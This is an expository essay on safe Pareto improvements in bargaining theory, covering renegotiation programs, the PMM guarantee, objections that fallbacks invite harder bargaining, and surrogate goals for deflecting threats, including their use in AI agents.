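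The published proof treats the small offers as a best reply to these beliefs, but for some selection functions they are not. Aliceland could offer Bobbesia nothing above 0 and still get 99 from the opponent it most expects. It would also get the full 100 from the more generous opponent, where the small offers might have brought slightly less. A small change to the programs repairs the proof. Aliceland's beliefs rule out the program that Bobbesia actually submits, so they don't restrict how Aliceland's program responds to it. Aliceland can therefore offer nothing extra to the opponents it expects and make the small offers to the one it actually meets.

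This also shows how little the proposition assumes about the players, who may be completely wrong about each other. It proves that no guarantee above the PMM can hold for all beliefs that satisfy the assumptions, but this isn't evidence that players will usually end up near the PMM. Macé and colleagues leave open which beliefs are enough for full efficiency.

### Games of other shapes

The strength of the PMM guarantee depends on the efficient outcomes of the base game. If two drivers only need to choose the same side of the road, both rank the outcomes in the same way, so the PMM is the payoff from choosing the same side and the guarantee gives full efficiency. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, every outcome is efficient, so there is no waste to remove. Each player's PMM payoff is then the worst payoff it can get anywhere in the game, so the guarantee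 does not improve on the worst case.

In a bargaining problem, a single lopsided outcome can weaken the guarantee. Suppose we add a fourth slot to the Scheduling Game, where meeting is worth 4 to player 1 and −10 to player 2. This meeting is efficient because it is the best outcome for player 1, so player 2's PMM payoff falls from 1 to −10. The last column below shows what CSR guarantees to players who would otherwise miss each other.

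| Meetings added to the Scheduling Game | PMM | Guaranteed instead of (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (4, −10) | (1, −10) | (1, 0) |
| (4, −10) and (−10, 4) | (−10, −10) | (0, 0) |

Player 2 doesn't fall to −10, because renegotiation never leaves a player worse off than its default. But player 2 is no longer guaranteed 1, even if neither player would ever have chosen the new slot. If we also add a matching slot that is terrible for player 1, the guarantee no longer improves the outcome of missed meetings. The same can happen in a war if each side regards some terms of surrender as worse than fighting.

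Player 2 can always avoid the fourth slot by naming a different one, so we might get a better guarantee by ignoring outcomes that give a player less than it can secure alone, which the published definition of the PMM includes. To exclude them, we would have to assume that player 1 has no serious hope of meeting in the fourth slot. Player 1's best realistic outcome would then be slot 1, which already gives player 2 a payoff of 1, so player 1 would lose nothing by offering that much.

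### Talking before playing

In *A Model of Pre-game Communication*, Rabin (1994) found a similar guarantee for two players who talk before a game but can't bind themselves. His main result is that if they are in equilibrium and talk for a long time, each gets at least its payoff from the efficient Nash equilibrium that is worst for it. He rejected the strong versions of the claims that talk leads players to a Nash equilibrium and that this equilibrium is efficient.

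Rabin's minimum is less sensitive to lopsided outcomes. Meeting in the fourth slot is not a Nash equilibrium, since player 2 would rather name another slot and get 0. Player 2's guaranteed payoff would therefore stay at 1. But Rabin's result requires the players to know more. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that it assumes each player knows the other's strategy exactly, apart from any randomisation. Rabin also studied negotiated rationalizability, a weaker concept that drops this assumption and is closer to subjective equilibrium, but under it players can end up below the PMM.

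*A suggested interpretation of some experimental results on preplay communication* (Costa-Gomes, 2002) notes that Rabin's non-equilibrium approach still yields lower bounds on expected payoffs when players can talk without limit. But players with wrong expectations may get less than they expected. CSR avoids this because the programs read each other, though it requires binding commitments and the belief that nobody will punish the use of a larger set.

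In *Cheap-talk pregame communication* (1991), Santos studied players who make announcements in sequence instead of simultaneously. DiGiovanni and colleagues report that, in a 2000 article, he obtained results for alternating announcements analogous to Rabin's.

Players can do better than the PMM if they start with a shared forecast of how everyone will act. In Jamison (2012), *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection*, players update this forecast after each credible announcement. An announcement is credible if it is close to a best response, either to the current forecast or to what the others have credibly announced so far. Jamison shows that optimal talk then leads to an efficient outcome. The players in the Costly War game have no shared forecast, and each commits without hearing from the other.

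### Different ideas of fairness

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related way to limit the damage when each side sincerely thinks the other is asking too much. His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played four times, in which constant cooperation gives payoffs of (12, 12) and constant defection gives (8, 8). Suppose the first agent thinks (12, 12) is fair and the second thinks (11, 13) is. If the first agent accepted (11, 13), it would reward others for adopting ideas of fairness that favour themselves.

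Yudkowsky suggests that the first agent could safely accept (10, 11). The second agent then gets less than the 12 it could have had under the first agent's idea of fairness, so it gains nothing from its different view. The second agent can accept for the same reason, because the first gets less than the 11 it could have had under the second agent's idea of fairness. Under his rule, an agent accepts an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than in the outcome it considers fair.

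In a comment on the proposal, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each agent exactly what the other thinks is fair for it. The agents would then get (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). In the Costly War game, if Aliceland thinks (60, 40) is fair and Bobbesia thinks (45, 55) is, Armstrong's rule gives them (45, 40) and wastes 15. If both take the most self-serving view of fairness, that they deserve the whole territory, the rule gives them (0, 0), which is the PMM. Parties with more moderate views do better than the PMM.

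Another commenter objected that under Armstrong's rule, an agent's payoff depends only on what the other agent considers fair, so it loses nothing by making its own idea of fairness more selfish. A spiteful agent, or one that breaks ties against others, could therefore do this to lower the other's payoff. Under Yudkowsky's rule, doing this would also lower the agent's own payoff, but the rule wastes a little more whenever two agents honestly disagree. CSR has a similar weakness to Armstrong's rule. Every outcome in player 1's projection of a missed meeting gives player 2 exactly 1, so player 2 loses nothing by refusing those that give player 1 more than 1.

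Macé and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with a joint procedure that guarantees the PMM if everyone uses it. The guarantee is easiest to see in Armstrong's version, because Yudkowsky's deducts a little more and lets the agents fall back on mutual defection if their views are too far apart. DiGiovanni and colleagues set out to prove that each player would choose to take part, which Yudkowsky had not done. A later post, *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), formalises Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

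In 2022, a writer known as Diffractor proposed that agents bargain upwards from the PMM by using it as the disagreement point, the outcome a bargaining method assumes if talks fail. This can reduce the advantage of the side that suffers less in a war. For example, suppose war costs Aliceland only 10 and Bobbesia 50, and the bargaining method gives both sides an equal gain over the disagreement point. Starting from war, Aliceland gets 70 and Bobbesia 30. Starting from the PMM, each gets 50 and nothing is wasted. But Aliceland would prefer to start from war, and Macé and colleagues note that Diffractor doesn't address how agents would coordinate on his solution.

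## Would an offer to renegotiate make the other side bargain harder?

In the Costly War game, each country gets −50 if talks fail and nobody renegotiates, but at least 0 under the PMM guarantee. A country with less to lose from failure has less reason to compromise. If Bobbesia demands more because Aliceland has offered to renegotiate, Aliceland may lose more in concessions than it gains by avoiding war.

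DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that it would not. Their results apply to players who are certain that nobody will treat them worse for using a renegotiation program (Assumption 4) or for adding a projection to the set they accept (Assumption 8). They call these assumptions mild, but the first open question in their discussion is which plausible conditions would violate them.

In his 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni distinguishes between counterparts who take part in a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) and those who opt out. Either kind might bargain harder against a player who is willing to take part. A player can influence participants by attaching conditions to the fallback, the outcome they get instead of conflict. A counterpart who opts out doesn't want the fallback and can ignore the conditions.

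### Why punishment seems pointless

DiGiovanni and colleagues defend both assumptions by arguing that player 2 has no reason to punish player 1's projection, because it gives player 2 no new way to gain at player 1's expense. Macé and colleagues add that if player 2 responds to the projection by shrinking its own set in a way that hurts player 1, it also hurts itself.

This is a good argument against spite. But it assumes player 2's set stays fixed when player 1 adds its projection, whereas player 2 chooses its set with some idea of what player 1 will offer.

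### Finnveden's objection

As DiGiovanni explains it, Lukas Finnveden objects that a PMP-extension offers a fallback to any counterpart that uses CSR, however aggressively it bargains, so the counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively.

For example, suppose player 1's old program accepts only slot 1 after a missed meeting. The table below shows the outcomes when three possible versions of player 2 play against this program and against its PMP-extension. Player 1's payoff comes first.

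| What player 2 accepts after a missed meeting | Against player 1's old program | Against the PMP-extension |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1, from everyone | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Only slots 2 and 3, from everyone | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Slot 1 from the old program, but only slots 2 and 3 from the extension | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 refuses slot 1 against the old program, the two don't meet. If it refuses against the extension, they meet in slot 3, which is worth as much to player 2 as slot 1 but gives player 1 only 1 instead of 3. Player 2 may even gain by refusing, since it might face a different player 1 who accepts slot 2 when its opponent won't take slot 1. If player 2 expects most programs to include a fallback, it should refuse.

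The bottom row has zeros because the published definition already contains some protection. The old program would have got slot 1 from this player 2, so the extension adds no fallback. Player 2 gains nothing by being strict only with players who extend their sets, but it can gain by being strict with everyone.

Taken literally, Assumption 8(ii) rules out only the program in the bottom row. A player 2 that refuses slot 1 from everyone treats the old program and the extension alike, and player 1 does better against it with the extension. So the proof of Theorem 3 still covers such opponents, and both players get their PMM payoffs. The objection undermines the claim that the fallback gives the other side no motive to be stricter, and player 1 may get 1 instead of the 3 it would have had if nobody had thought of fallbacks. A player 2 that noticed the fallback but overlooked its limits might also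 choose the program in the bottom row, and player 1 would then lose 3 by extending its set.

### Making the fallback conditional

DiGiovanni accepts that the CSR algorithm needs reworking and proposes that agent A offer agent B a fallback only if B doesn't bargain harder against agents who use SPIs. If B bargained harder, it would then lose the fallback that made bargaining harder attractive.

Players in a program game can check such a condition because they can read each other's code. Player 1's program could run player 2's program against two versions of itself, one with a fallback and one without, and compare the sets that player 2 names. If player 2 names a less favourable set against the version with the fallback, player 1 withdraws the fallback.

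A formal version has to avoid circularity. The version of player 1 that has the fallback also contains the test, and player 2's program may contain the same test of player 1. Each test could then depend on the other's result and run forever, which the rules of program games forbid. DiGiovanni writes that the repair appears straightforward, but he and his colleagues still need to confirm that it makes sense formally. The published proof covers only the original algorithm.

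Macé and colleagues describe an informal version of the conditional offer in the Costly War game. Aliceland bargains in the same way whether or not the countries have replaced war with something better, and it agrees to the replacement only if Bobbesia also bargains the same way in both cases. If Bobbesia does, Aliceland can't end up worse off by proposing a replacement. Otherwise, they bargain under the threat of the original war.

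Aliceland also has to believe that if Bobbesia doesn't meet the condition, it will bargain exactly as it would have if Aliceland had proposed nothing. The condition can't ensure this. DiGiovanni likewise says that conditional offers in general discourage participants from bargaining harder, but that the theory still needs an assumption about those who opt out.

Conditions also have a drawback, because withholding the fallback lets the conflict happen. A player who mistakes an honest counterpart for an exploiter ends up with the missed meeting or the war. When the counterpart really is stricter with the extension, withholding the fallback gives both players 0, as the bottom row of the table shows.

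### Judging the other side by coarse facts

A counterpart who opts out has no fallback to exploit, so we might expect it to ignore the renegotiation code and respond only to the default, provided it examines the program closely enough to find the default. DiGiovanni credits James Faville and Finnveden with the objection that agents may base their demands on much coarser facts, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all.

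Players might deliberately ignore the details of an opponent's demand, because those who respond to such details can be easy to exploit, as the conceding program was in the Scheduling Game. If a player ignores the details, the opponent has no reason to tailor them.

As a made-up example, suppose player 2 never renegotiates and checks only whether player 1 does. It believes that half of the players who renegotiate would give way if it insisted on slot 2, compared with one in five of those who don't. It might believe this because it thinks cautious players are more likely to use SPIs. If player 2 insists on slot 2, it gets 3 if player 1 gives way and 0 otherwise. If it concedes slot 1, it gets 1.

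| Player 1's program | Player 2 insists on slot 2 | Player 2 concedes slot 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Renegotiates | 1.5 | 1 |
| Does not renegotiate | 0.6 | 1 |

Player 2 therefore insists against players who renegotiate and concedes to the rest. If player 1's default is "always slot 1", player 1 gets 3 without renegotiation code and 0 with it. The default is as firm as before, but player 2 doesn't look at it and so can't tell player 1 from the softer players who renegotiate. This violates Assumption 4. Making the fallback conditional doesn't help, because player 2 has already given it up.

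Player 2 does lose something by opting out. If it also used renegotiation, insisting on slot 2 but accepting slot 3 after a clash, it would get 3 against half of the players who renegotiate and 1 against the other half. Its average would be 2 instead of 1.5, provided that those players attach no conditions.

If they do attach conditions, player 2 has to treat everyone alike to qualify. Insisting against everyone would then earn it 2 from players who renegotiate and 0.6 from those who don't, compared with 1.5 and 1 under its current policy. Player 2 gains from this only if more than four-ninths of the players it might meet renegotiate. Where SPIs are rare, it does better by opting out and discriminating against the few who use them.

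Whether a player has renegotiation code may also become less informative. If players without the code received more concessions, softer players would leave it out too, and its absence would no longer be a sign of firmness. DiGiovanni also thinks that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use SPIs by default. If nearly all of them do, learning that one system uses SPIs reveals almost nothing about how firm it is. But an agent that makes a single commitment early on, when few others use SPIs, can't rely on either effect. DiGiovanni still wants to test the theory against this objection, among others.

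### Higher demands from the start

Demands may also rise without anyone reacting to the other side's program. People with insurance tend to take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. DiGiovanni sees a similar problem with SPIs, because agents who expect an SPI to make any conflict less severe may choose higher demands from the start.

Suppose player 2 in the Scheduling Game can settle for a payoff of 2, the average value of a fair coin toss between slots 1 and 2. It can instead hold out for slot 2, which is worth 3, and succeed with probability $q$.

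| If holding out fails | Value of holding out | Better than settling if |
|---|---|---|
| The players miss each other: 0 | $3q$ | $q > 2/3$ |
| They fall back to slot 3: 1 | $3q + (1-q) = 1 + 2q$ | $q > 1/2$ |

If player 2 puts $q$ at 0.6, it settles when there is no fallback and holds out when there is one. The fallback raises its expected payoff from 2 to 2.2. Player 1 would have got 2 from the settlement, but now gets 1 whether it gives up slot 2 or ends up in slot 3. If player 1 reasons in the same way about slot 1, both hold out and end up in slot 3, where each gets 1 instead of 2.

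The definition of an SPI doesn't rule this out, because it compares payoffs with and without the SPI for the same original programs. If both players were going to hold out anyway, the fallback makes both better off. Here they hold out *because* of the fallback, and both would have done better without it.

More generally, suppose settling is worth $s$, success is worth $h$ and failure is worth $f$. Then holding out is better than settling if

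$$q > \frac{s-f}{h-f}.$$

A better fallback raises $f$, so holding out becomes worthwhile at a lower probability of success. In the Costly War game, where an even split is worth 50 and the whole territory is worth 100, replacing a war worth −50 with the PMM lowers this threshold from two-thirds to one-half, as in the Scheduling Game. The effect on incentives is largest in the disputes where the fallback prevents the most harm. If the war were worth −500 to each side, for example, the threshold would fall from eleven-twelfths to one-half.

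Harder bargaining can cancel much of the benefit. Suppose the countries facing a war worth −500 would agree on an even split 99 times out of 100 and otherwise fight. Each then expects 44.5. With the PMM as a fallback, a clash is worth 0 instead of −500, but each country gains only if they clash less than 11 per cent of the time. If the fallback led them to clash half the time, each would expect only 25, although they would never fight. A less generous fallback changes incentives less. For example, replacing a war worth −50 with one worth −40 lowers the threshold only from 67 to 64 per cent.

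### Participation and foreknowledge independence

Other parties can anticipate this, and DiGiovanni expects them to take part in an SPI only if their participation doesn't encourage higher demands. Exactly what they would require is an open question. He defines three relevant properties of a full strategy $(\mathbf{f}, \mathbf{p})$, which consists of an SPI $\mathbf{f}$ and the original programs $\mathbf{p}$ that the agents apply it to. Let $d(p_i)$ be the demands that agent $i$'s program makes.

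A full strategy is **demand-preserving** if the SPI doesn't change anyone's demands:

$$d\big(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{p})_i\big) = d(p_i) \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Renegotiation programs meet this condition because they keep their defaults. But the condition doesn't restrict how the agents chose their original programs, so player 2 can still have a demand-preserving strategy if it holds out because it expects a fallback.

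**Participation independence** requires demand preservation and also requires each agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part. Let $p_i^P(\mathbf{f})$ be the program that agent $i$ would have chosen if the other agents had used their original programs instead of the transformed ones. The added condition is $p_i = p_i^P(\mathbf{f})$.

**Foreknowledge independence** requires demand preservation and also requires each agent to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. Let $p_i^F(\mathbf{f})$ be the program that agent $i$ would have chosen if it had *believed* that the other agents would use their original programs. The added condition is $p_i = p_i^F(\mathbf{f})$.

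DiGiovanni gives an example of an agent that satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence. The agent demands 60 per cent of a resource whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI, so its demand doesn't depend on what the counterpart does. But it would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known that the counterpart wouldn't take part, so its demand depends on what it expects the counterpart to do.

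The player 2 that puts $q$ at 0.6 has the same combination of properties. It would settle if it knew that player 1's program had no fallback, but because it has to choose before seeing that program, it would hold out whether or not there was a fallback. In a game with simultaneous choices, every player satisfies the added condition for participation independence, since nobody can adapt to a choice they haven't seen. The condition is a restriction only if one side commits after the other.

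The argument for participation independence is that joining an SPI with such an agent leaves a party in no worse a bargaining position than refusing. DiGiovanni says that in the simultaneous setting, participation independence and the belief assumptions are enough for each agent to prefer the SPI. If player 1 is also going to insist on its favourite slot, joining gives it 1 instead of 0, so it should join. It would prefer the settlement worth 2, but refusing wouldn't get it that settlement, because player 2's demand depends on what player 2 expects, not on what player 1 does.

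Foreknowledge independence would prevent this loss, since player 2 would have to settle whenever it would have settled without a fallback. DiGiovanni says the precise argument for requiring it is less clear, though some SPI researchers consider it important. He points to one advantage it has in dealing with agents who never use SPIs. Suppose such an agent demands 50 per cent. If its counterpart has raised its demand from 50 to 60 per cent in the hope of a fallback, the two will clash and there will be no fallback. If the counterpart satisfies foreknowledge independence, it still demands 50 per cent and they reach a deal.

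DiGiovanni calls all these formal definitions provisional. He wants to make them precise enough to compare, and to find out whether agents need foreknowledge independence or only a weaker condition.

### Can people act as if they had never heard of SPIs?

Vojtěch Kovařík, whom DiGiovanni cites on foreknowledge independence, has raised a similar objection to SPIs for delegates. He imagines principals who have already sent out their representatives and can no longer influence them. A previously unknown fairy then offers the principals a contract that replaces some bad outcomes with better ones. They can safely sign it because nobody could have prepared for it. Kovařík objects that the usual presentation of SPIs implicitly relies on this kind of surprise, whereas real principals may know about SPIs when they choose and instruct their representatives.

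His example is a merchant whose caravan has to pass some bandits. By default, the bandits come armed and the caravan gives in. Under the SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan should respond as if they had weapons. The merchant's payoff comes first.

| | Bandits come armed | Bandits use the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| **Merchant tells the caravan to give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Merchant tells the caravan to resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

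Both sides gain from the SPI if the caravan still gives in. But a merchant who expects unarmed bandits does better by telling the caravan to resist, which leaves the bandits with a payoff of −1 instead of 3. If the bandits can visibly commit before the merchant gives instructions, they should refuse the SPI and keep their weapons, because the merchant will then tell the caravan to give in.

The merchant doesn't have to plan any of this. Kovařík notes that once clashes are less harmful, principals may come to favour tougher representatives without thinking about why. Tougher representatives may also become more common because they do better. The other side would find it very hard to detect such changes. He concludes only that SPIs may work less well than the theory suggests.

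Oesterheld replied that he knew of the condition and agreed that it matters. In a remark that DiGiovanni quotes, he considers instructing an AI to manage his resources in 20 years' time. He says it would be a problem if he made many decisions differently in the meantime because he knew he would be using surrogate goals, which draw threats away from what an agent originally cares about.

But he finds the condition less unrealistic than Kovařík does. If an agent changes its own goals immediately, the new goals guide all its later decisions, so it has no time to prepare. The condition is also easier to meet if the SPI applies only to one isolated dispute.

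Oesterheld gives the example of two parties who send lawyers to play the changed game for them. The parties contract to pay the lawyers only in proportion to the changed game's payoffs. The lawyers may know that a threat is harmless to their clients, but its being carried out would still reduce their fees, so they take it as seriously as a real one. They also have a reason to ignore a client who privately begs them never to give in.

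A client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer. Oesterheld answers that people might use their regular lawyer, and that it is probably hard to tell how aggressive different lawyers are. Kovařík suspects that people are better at judging this than they realise.

The lawyers make a good case for SPIs in a single dispute between parties who don't choose their representatives for the occasion. Kovařík is more worried about institutions that use many AI systems in repeated dealings with each other. If SPIs become common, each institution has an incentive to use more aggressive systems, and those that resist may lose out.

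The merchant could commit to treating unarmed bandits as the caravan would treat armed ones. This alone doesn't help the bandits, because the merchant could then tell the caravan to resist both kinds. The merchant would also have to commit to the policy it would have chosen if the bandits could not come unarmed. Kovařík agrees that such a commitment would answer his objection, but he doesn't know how people could make it. He thinks it may be more realistic for some very advanced AI systems.

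### Weighing the risk instead of ruling it out

These objections give a careful player several reasons to think the other side might bargain harder. But a player who maximises expected utility can accept that risk as long as it expects at least as much benefit as harm from renegotiating.

Let $g$ be the probability that renegotiation turns a clash into something better, and let $G$ be the size of that improvement. Let $e$ be the probability that the offer to renegotiate makes the other side withhold something it would otherwise have conceded, and let $L$ be the resulting loss. The player should be willing to renegotiate if

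$$gG \ge eL.$$

Being certain that nobody will punish renegotiation is the special case where $e = 0$.

In an earlier example, renegotiation raised player 1's expected utility from 1.2 to 1.4, made up of a 0.4 chance of getting slot 1 from a conceding program and a 0.2 chance of slot 3. Now suppose that a fraction $x$ of the conceding programs don't yield to a player who renegotiates. Renegotiation is then worth

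$$3 \times 0.4(1-x) + 0.2 = 1.4 - 1.2x,$$

which is at least 1.2 as long as $x$ is no more than one-sixth. Player 1 should still renegotiate even if it expects one in ten of its potential conceders to hold firm because of it.

This condition is more plausible than certainty, but it gives a weaker result. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that every player whose beliefs meet their assumptions is willing to renegotiate, whatever probabilities it assigns to the remaining possibilities. Under the weaker condition, a player's willingness depends on those probabilities, and both players have to find the odds good enough.

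Players who see no chance of gaining from renegotiation do need to be certain that they won't be punished for it. For them $g$ is zero, so even a tiny risk of punishment makes them strictly prefer not to renegotiate, and the tie-breaking rule no longer applies.

For everyone else, the acceptable risk depends on the stakes and on whether the other side takes part in the SPI. Suppose Bobbesia would have conceded the whole territory, worth 100 to Aliceland, but refuses because Aliceland has offered to renegotiate. Aliceland then falls back to the PMM and gets 0 if Bobbesia takes part in the SPI, but they go to war if Bobbesia has opted out. The table shows how large the risk $e$ can be before Aliceland should withdraw its offer.

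| Payoff from war | Gain when renegotiation prevents it | Largest acceptable $e$ if Bobbesia takes part | Largest acceptable $e$ if Bobbesia opts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 50 | $g/2$ | $g/3$ |
| −500 | 500 | $5g$ | $5g/6$ |

When war is catastrophic, Aliceland can accept participants exploiting it five times as often as renegotiation saves it from war, because when exploited it loses the territory but avoids war. It has much less room for error with a Bobbesia that opts out, because harder bargaining then leads to war. A conditional fallback can discourage participants from bargaining harder, but Aliceland still has to rely on its beliefs about counterparts who opt out.

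## Can one side make such a commitment alone?

A renegotiation program doesn't help Aliceland if Bobbesia has opted out, but some safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) need a commitment from only one side. The best-known example is the surrogate goal, which an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about.

### What "bilateral" can mean

Calling a commitment bilateral can mean that it takes effect only if both sides make it, that neither side would make it without an agreement, or that the two sides have to match their choices. A commitment can have some of these properties without having all of them.

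| Commitment | Takes effect only if both make it? | Would a player choose it without an agreement? | What has to match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-matching program in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | Yes, because it does at least as well as "always defect" | The whole text |
| Renegotiation with a single proposal | Yes | Yes, if the player is certain that nobody will punish renegotiation | The template and the proposed outcome |
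| Conditional set-valued renegotiation (CSR) with projections | Yes | Yes, if the player is certain that nobody will punish CSR or the projection | The template and the selection function |

DiGiovanni compares renegotiation with the copy-matching program. Each works only against a program of its own kind, but a player can submit either one without a promise from the other side. He adds that the copy-matching program requires no coordination. This is true in that the players don't have to negotiate, but if they write their programs separately and one names a variable differently, the texts don't match and both players defect.

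Renegotiation is less fragile because the program looks for a template rather than an identical copy. The players still need a shared convention for what renegotiation code looks like, though they don't need to agree on which outcome is fair. If they invent two different forms of the code, each program treats the other as one that doesn't renegotiate, and both play their defaults. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave to later work the study of players who can't check templates so precisely, or who don't take part in the program game at all.

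### How a surrogate goal deflects a threat

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016 in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to the center's research list, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann (2017) coined the term in the first published account, a blog post titled *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

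Baumann imagines a woman who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. An extortionist could demand her money and threaten to kill her. To prepare, she changes her utility function from $U$ to $U' = U + V$, where $V$ puts great weight on preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. The extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere. She takes this as seriously as a death threat, so she may still hand over the money. But if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she loses nothing she cared about before the change.

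The surrogate goal removes only the harm done when a threat fails and the threatener carries it out. It doesn't stop extortion or reduce what the target hands over.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. A rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a business leaves the local market. The business instructs its AI agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and no risk to the business's reputation.

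### Conceding equally to both threats

An agent doesn't have to change its preferences in general to get this effect. DiGiovanni describes a bargaining policy that achieves the same thing, based on joint work with several other researchers. For a given demand, let $\pi_O(c)$ be the probability that the target concedes to a threat against its original goal, where $c$ is what it would cost the threatener to carry out the threat. Let $\pi_S(c)$ be the same probability for an equally credible threat against the surrogate goal. The policy is $\alpha$-concession-equivalent if, for every demand,

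$$\pi_S(c) = \pi_O(\alpha c).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the target responds the same way to two threats that cost the threatener the same. With $\alpha = 1.25$, it responds to a surrogate threat that costs 80 as it would to an original threat that costs 100.

Suppose leaving the market would cost the business 200 and bring the rival 200. The advertisements would cost the rival 100 and the business 500. To make such threats less profitable, the business concedes to 60 per cent of them and resists the rest. The rival always carries out a threat that fails.

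| Threat | Rival's payoff if the business resists | Business's payoff if it resists | Rival's expected payoff | Business's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the advertisements | −100 | −500 | 80 | −320 |
| Burn $100 ($\alpha = 1$) | −100 | 0 | 80 | −120 |
| Burn $80 ($\alpha = 1.25$) | −80 | 0 | 88 | −120 |

As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, at $\alpha = 1$ the rival is indifferent between the two threats and might still run the advertisements. At $\alpha = 1.25$ it prefers to burn money. Both sides then do at least as well whether or not the business concedes, so the improvement doesn't depend on the 60 per cent figure.

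DiGiovanni calls this only approximately an SPI, because a cheaper threat can make the threatener slightly more demanding. The lower cost can also attract new threats. Suppose the business conceded only 30 per cent of the time. The rival would then lose 10 on average by threatening to run advertisements, so it would leave the business alone. But it would gain 4 on average by threatening to burn $80, and the business would lose 60 on average from a threat that the rival would not otherwise have made. If $\alpha$ were 1.05, carrying out the surrogate threat would cost about 95 and the rival would still stay away, which is a reason to keep $\alpha$ only just above 1.

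Oesterheld and colleagues mention that the business could also break the tie by conceding less often to threats against its original goal. If it conceded to only half of them, threatening to run advertisements would be worth 50 to the rival, which would then prefer to threaten to burn $100, worth 80. But a rival that didn't know about or understand the surrogate goal would keep threatening to run advertisements. The business would resist more of these threats, and its expected payoff would fall from −320 to −350.

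### The threatener has to understand and believe it

A surrogate goal works only if the threatener knows about it and thinks it is real. If the extortionist thinks the platinum sphere is a ruse, he threatens to kill the woman as before. Baumann notes that this is no worse for her than if she had never changed her goals, since she still responds to death threats.

Paying the threatener to take the risk helps only a little. Suppose the rival in the example thinks the business may be pretending and would never concede to a threat to burn money. With $\alpha = 1.25$, the rival still prefers to burn money if it puts the chance of this below about 5 per cent. Raising $\alpha$ to 2 increases the limit to about 13 per cent. Even if the surrogate threat cost nothing, a rival that put the chance above one-third would choose the advertisements.

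An agent that has already changed its goals also has a reason to hide the change, because threateners who learn of it can target the new goal. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. He also suggests that threateners might simulate an advanced AI system to verify its goals, or developers could build in the surrogate goal from the start.

People usually infer what others value from their behaviour. Avoiding danger, for example, is good evidence that a person wants to live. But a surrogate goal should not interfere with ordinary life, so its owner ideally devotes no resources to it when nobody is making threats. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that this conflicts with making the goal believable if behaviour is the main evidence of an agent's values. The agent can either waste some resources on the surrogate goal to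 make it believable or find a way to show its goals directly.

The choice of goal matters too. Platinum spheres of that size don't occur naturally, so the woman can otherwise live as she did before. Preventing murder would be a poor choice, because one death threat would target both the old goal and the new one. Even when the goals are unrelated, an extortionist may threaten both at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests making the surrogate goal unlimited, for example by caring about the size of the sphere, so that the extortionist can do this by threatening to make a larger one instead.

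Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would not want to keep it. Once the woman cares about spheres, she has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to delete the first one so that nobody can use it against her. Baumann replied that she could commit to making no further changes, but admitted that it isn't clear how. A bargaining policy avoids part of this problem because it leaves the agent's underlying goals unchanged, but the agent still has to bind itself to the policy. Otherwise it would have no reason to give anything up to prevent a harmless fire.

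### When the threatener knows its own costs better

The target must also guess which threat the other side will find cheaper. The rival in the example may already own advertising space, so the campaign would cost it only $60. It would then run the advertisements even though the business treats burning $80 as an equally serious threat. The business could choose a larger $\alpha$ to cover such cases, but every rival would benefit, including those who would have burned the money anyway.

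Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this trade-off. Let $\theta_O$ be the threatener's payoff from carrying out the original threat and $\theta_S$ its payoff from carrying out the surrogate threat. Only the threatener knows these numbers. It believes that the surrogate goal is real, and it targets that goal whenever $\theta_S > \theta_O$. If $p$ is the probability that the threatener carries out its threat and $T$ is the harm the original threat would do, the target gains on average

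$$p\,T \cdot P(\theta_S > \theta_O).$$

The target's loss comes from bargaining. Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what they get if talks fail. Under this rule, a threatener whose threat costs $C$ to carry out receives a payment of $\kappa(T - C)/2$, where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how credible the threat is. (Baumann writes $\alpha$ for this, but it has nothing to do with the cost ratio above.) When a surrogate goal makes the threat cheaper, the payment rises by $\kappa/2$ times the saving. The expected loss is therefore

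$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\, E\big[\max(\theta_S - \theta_O,\, 0)\big].$$

In Baumann's example, both payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average of $\theta_O$ is 0 and the average of $\theta_S$ is $\mu$, so a higher $\mu$ means the surrogate goal is more convenient for threateners. The table applies his formulas with the made-up values $\kappa = 1$ and $p = 0.05$.

| $\mu$ | Chance that the threat targets the surrogate goal | Bargaining loss | Net gain if $T = 10$ | Net gain if $T = 100$ |
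|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 24% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 | −0.03 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 | −0.22 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 | −0.56 | 3.58 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 | −1.01 | 3.41 |

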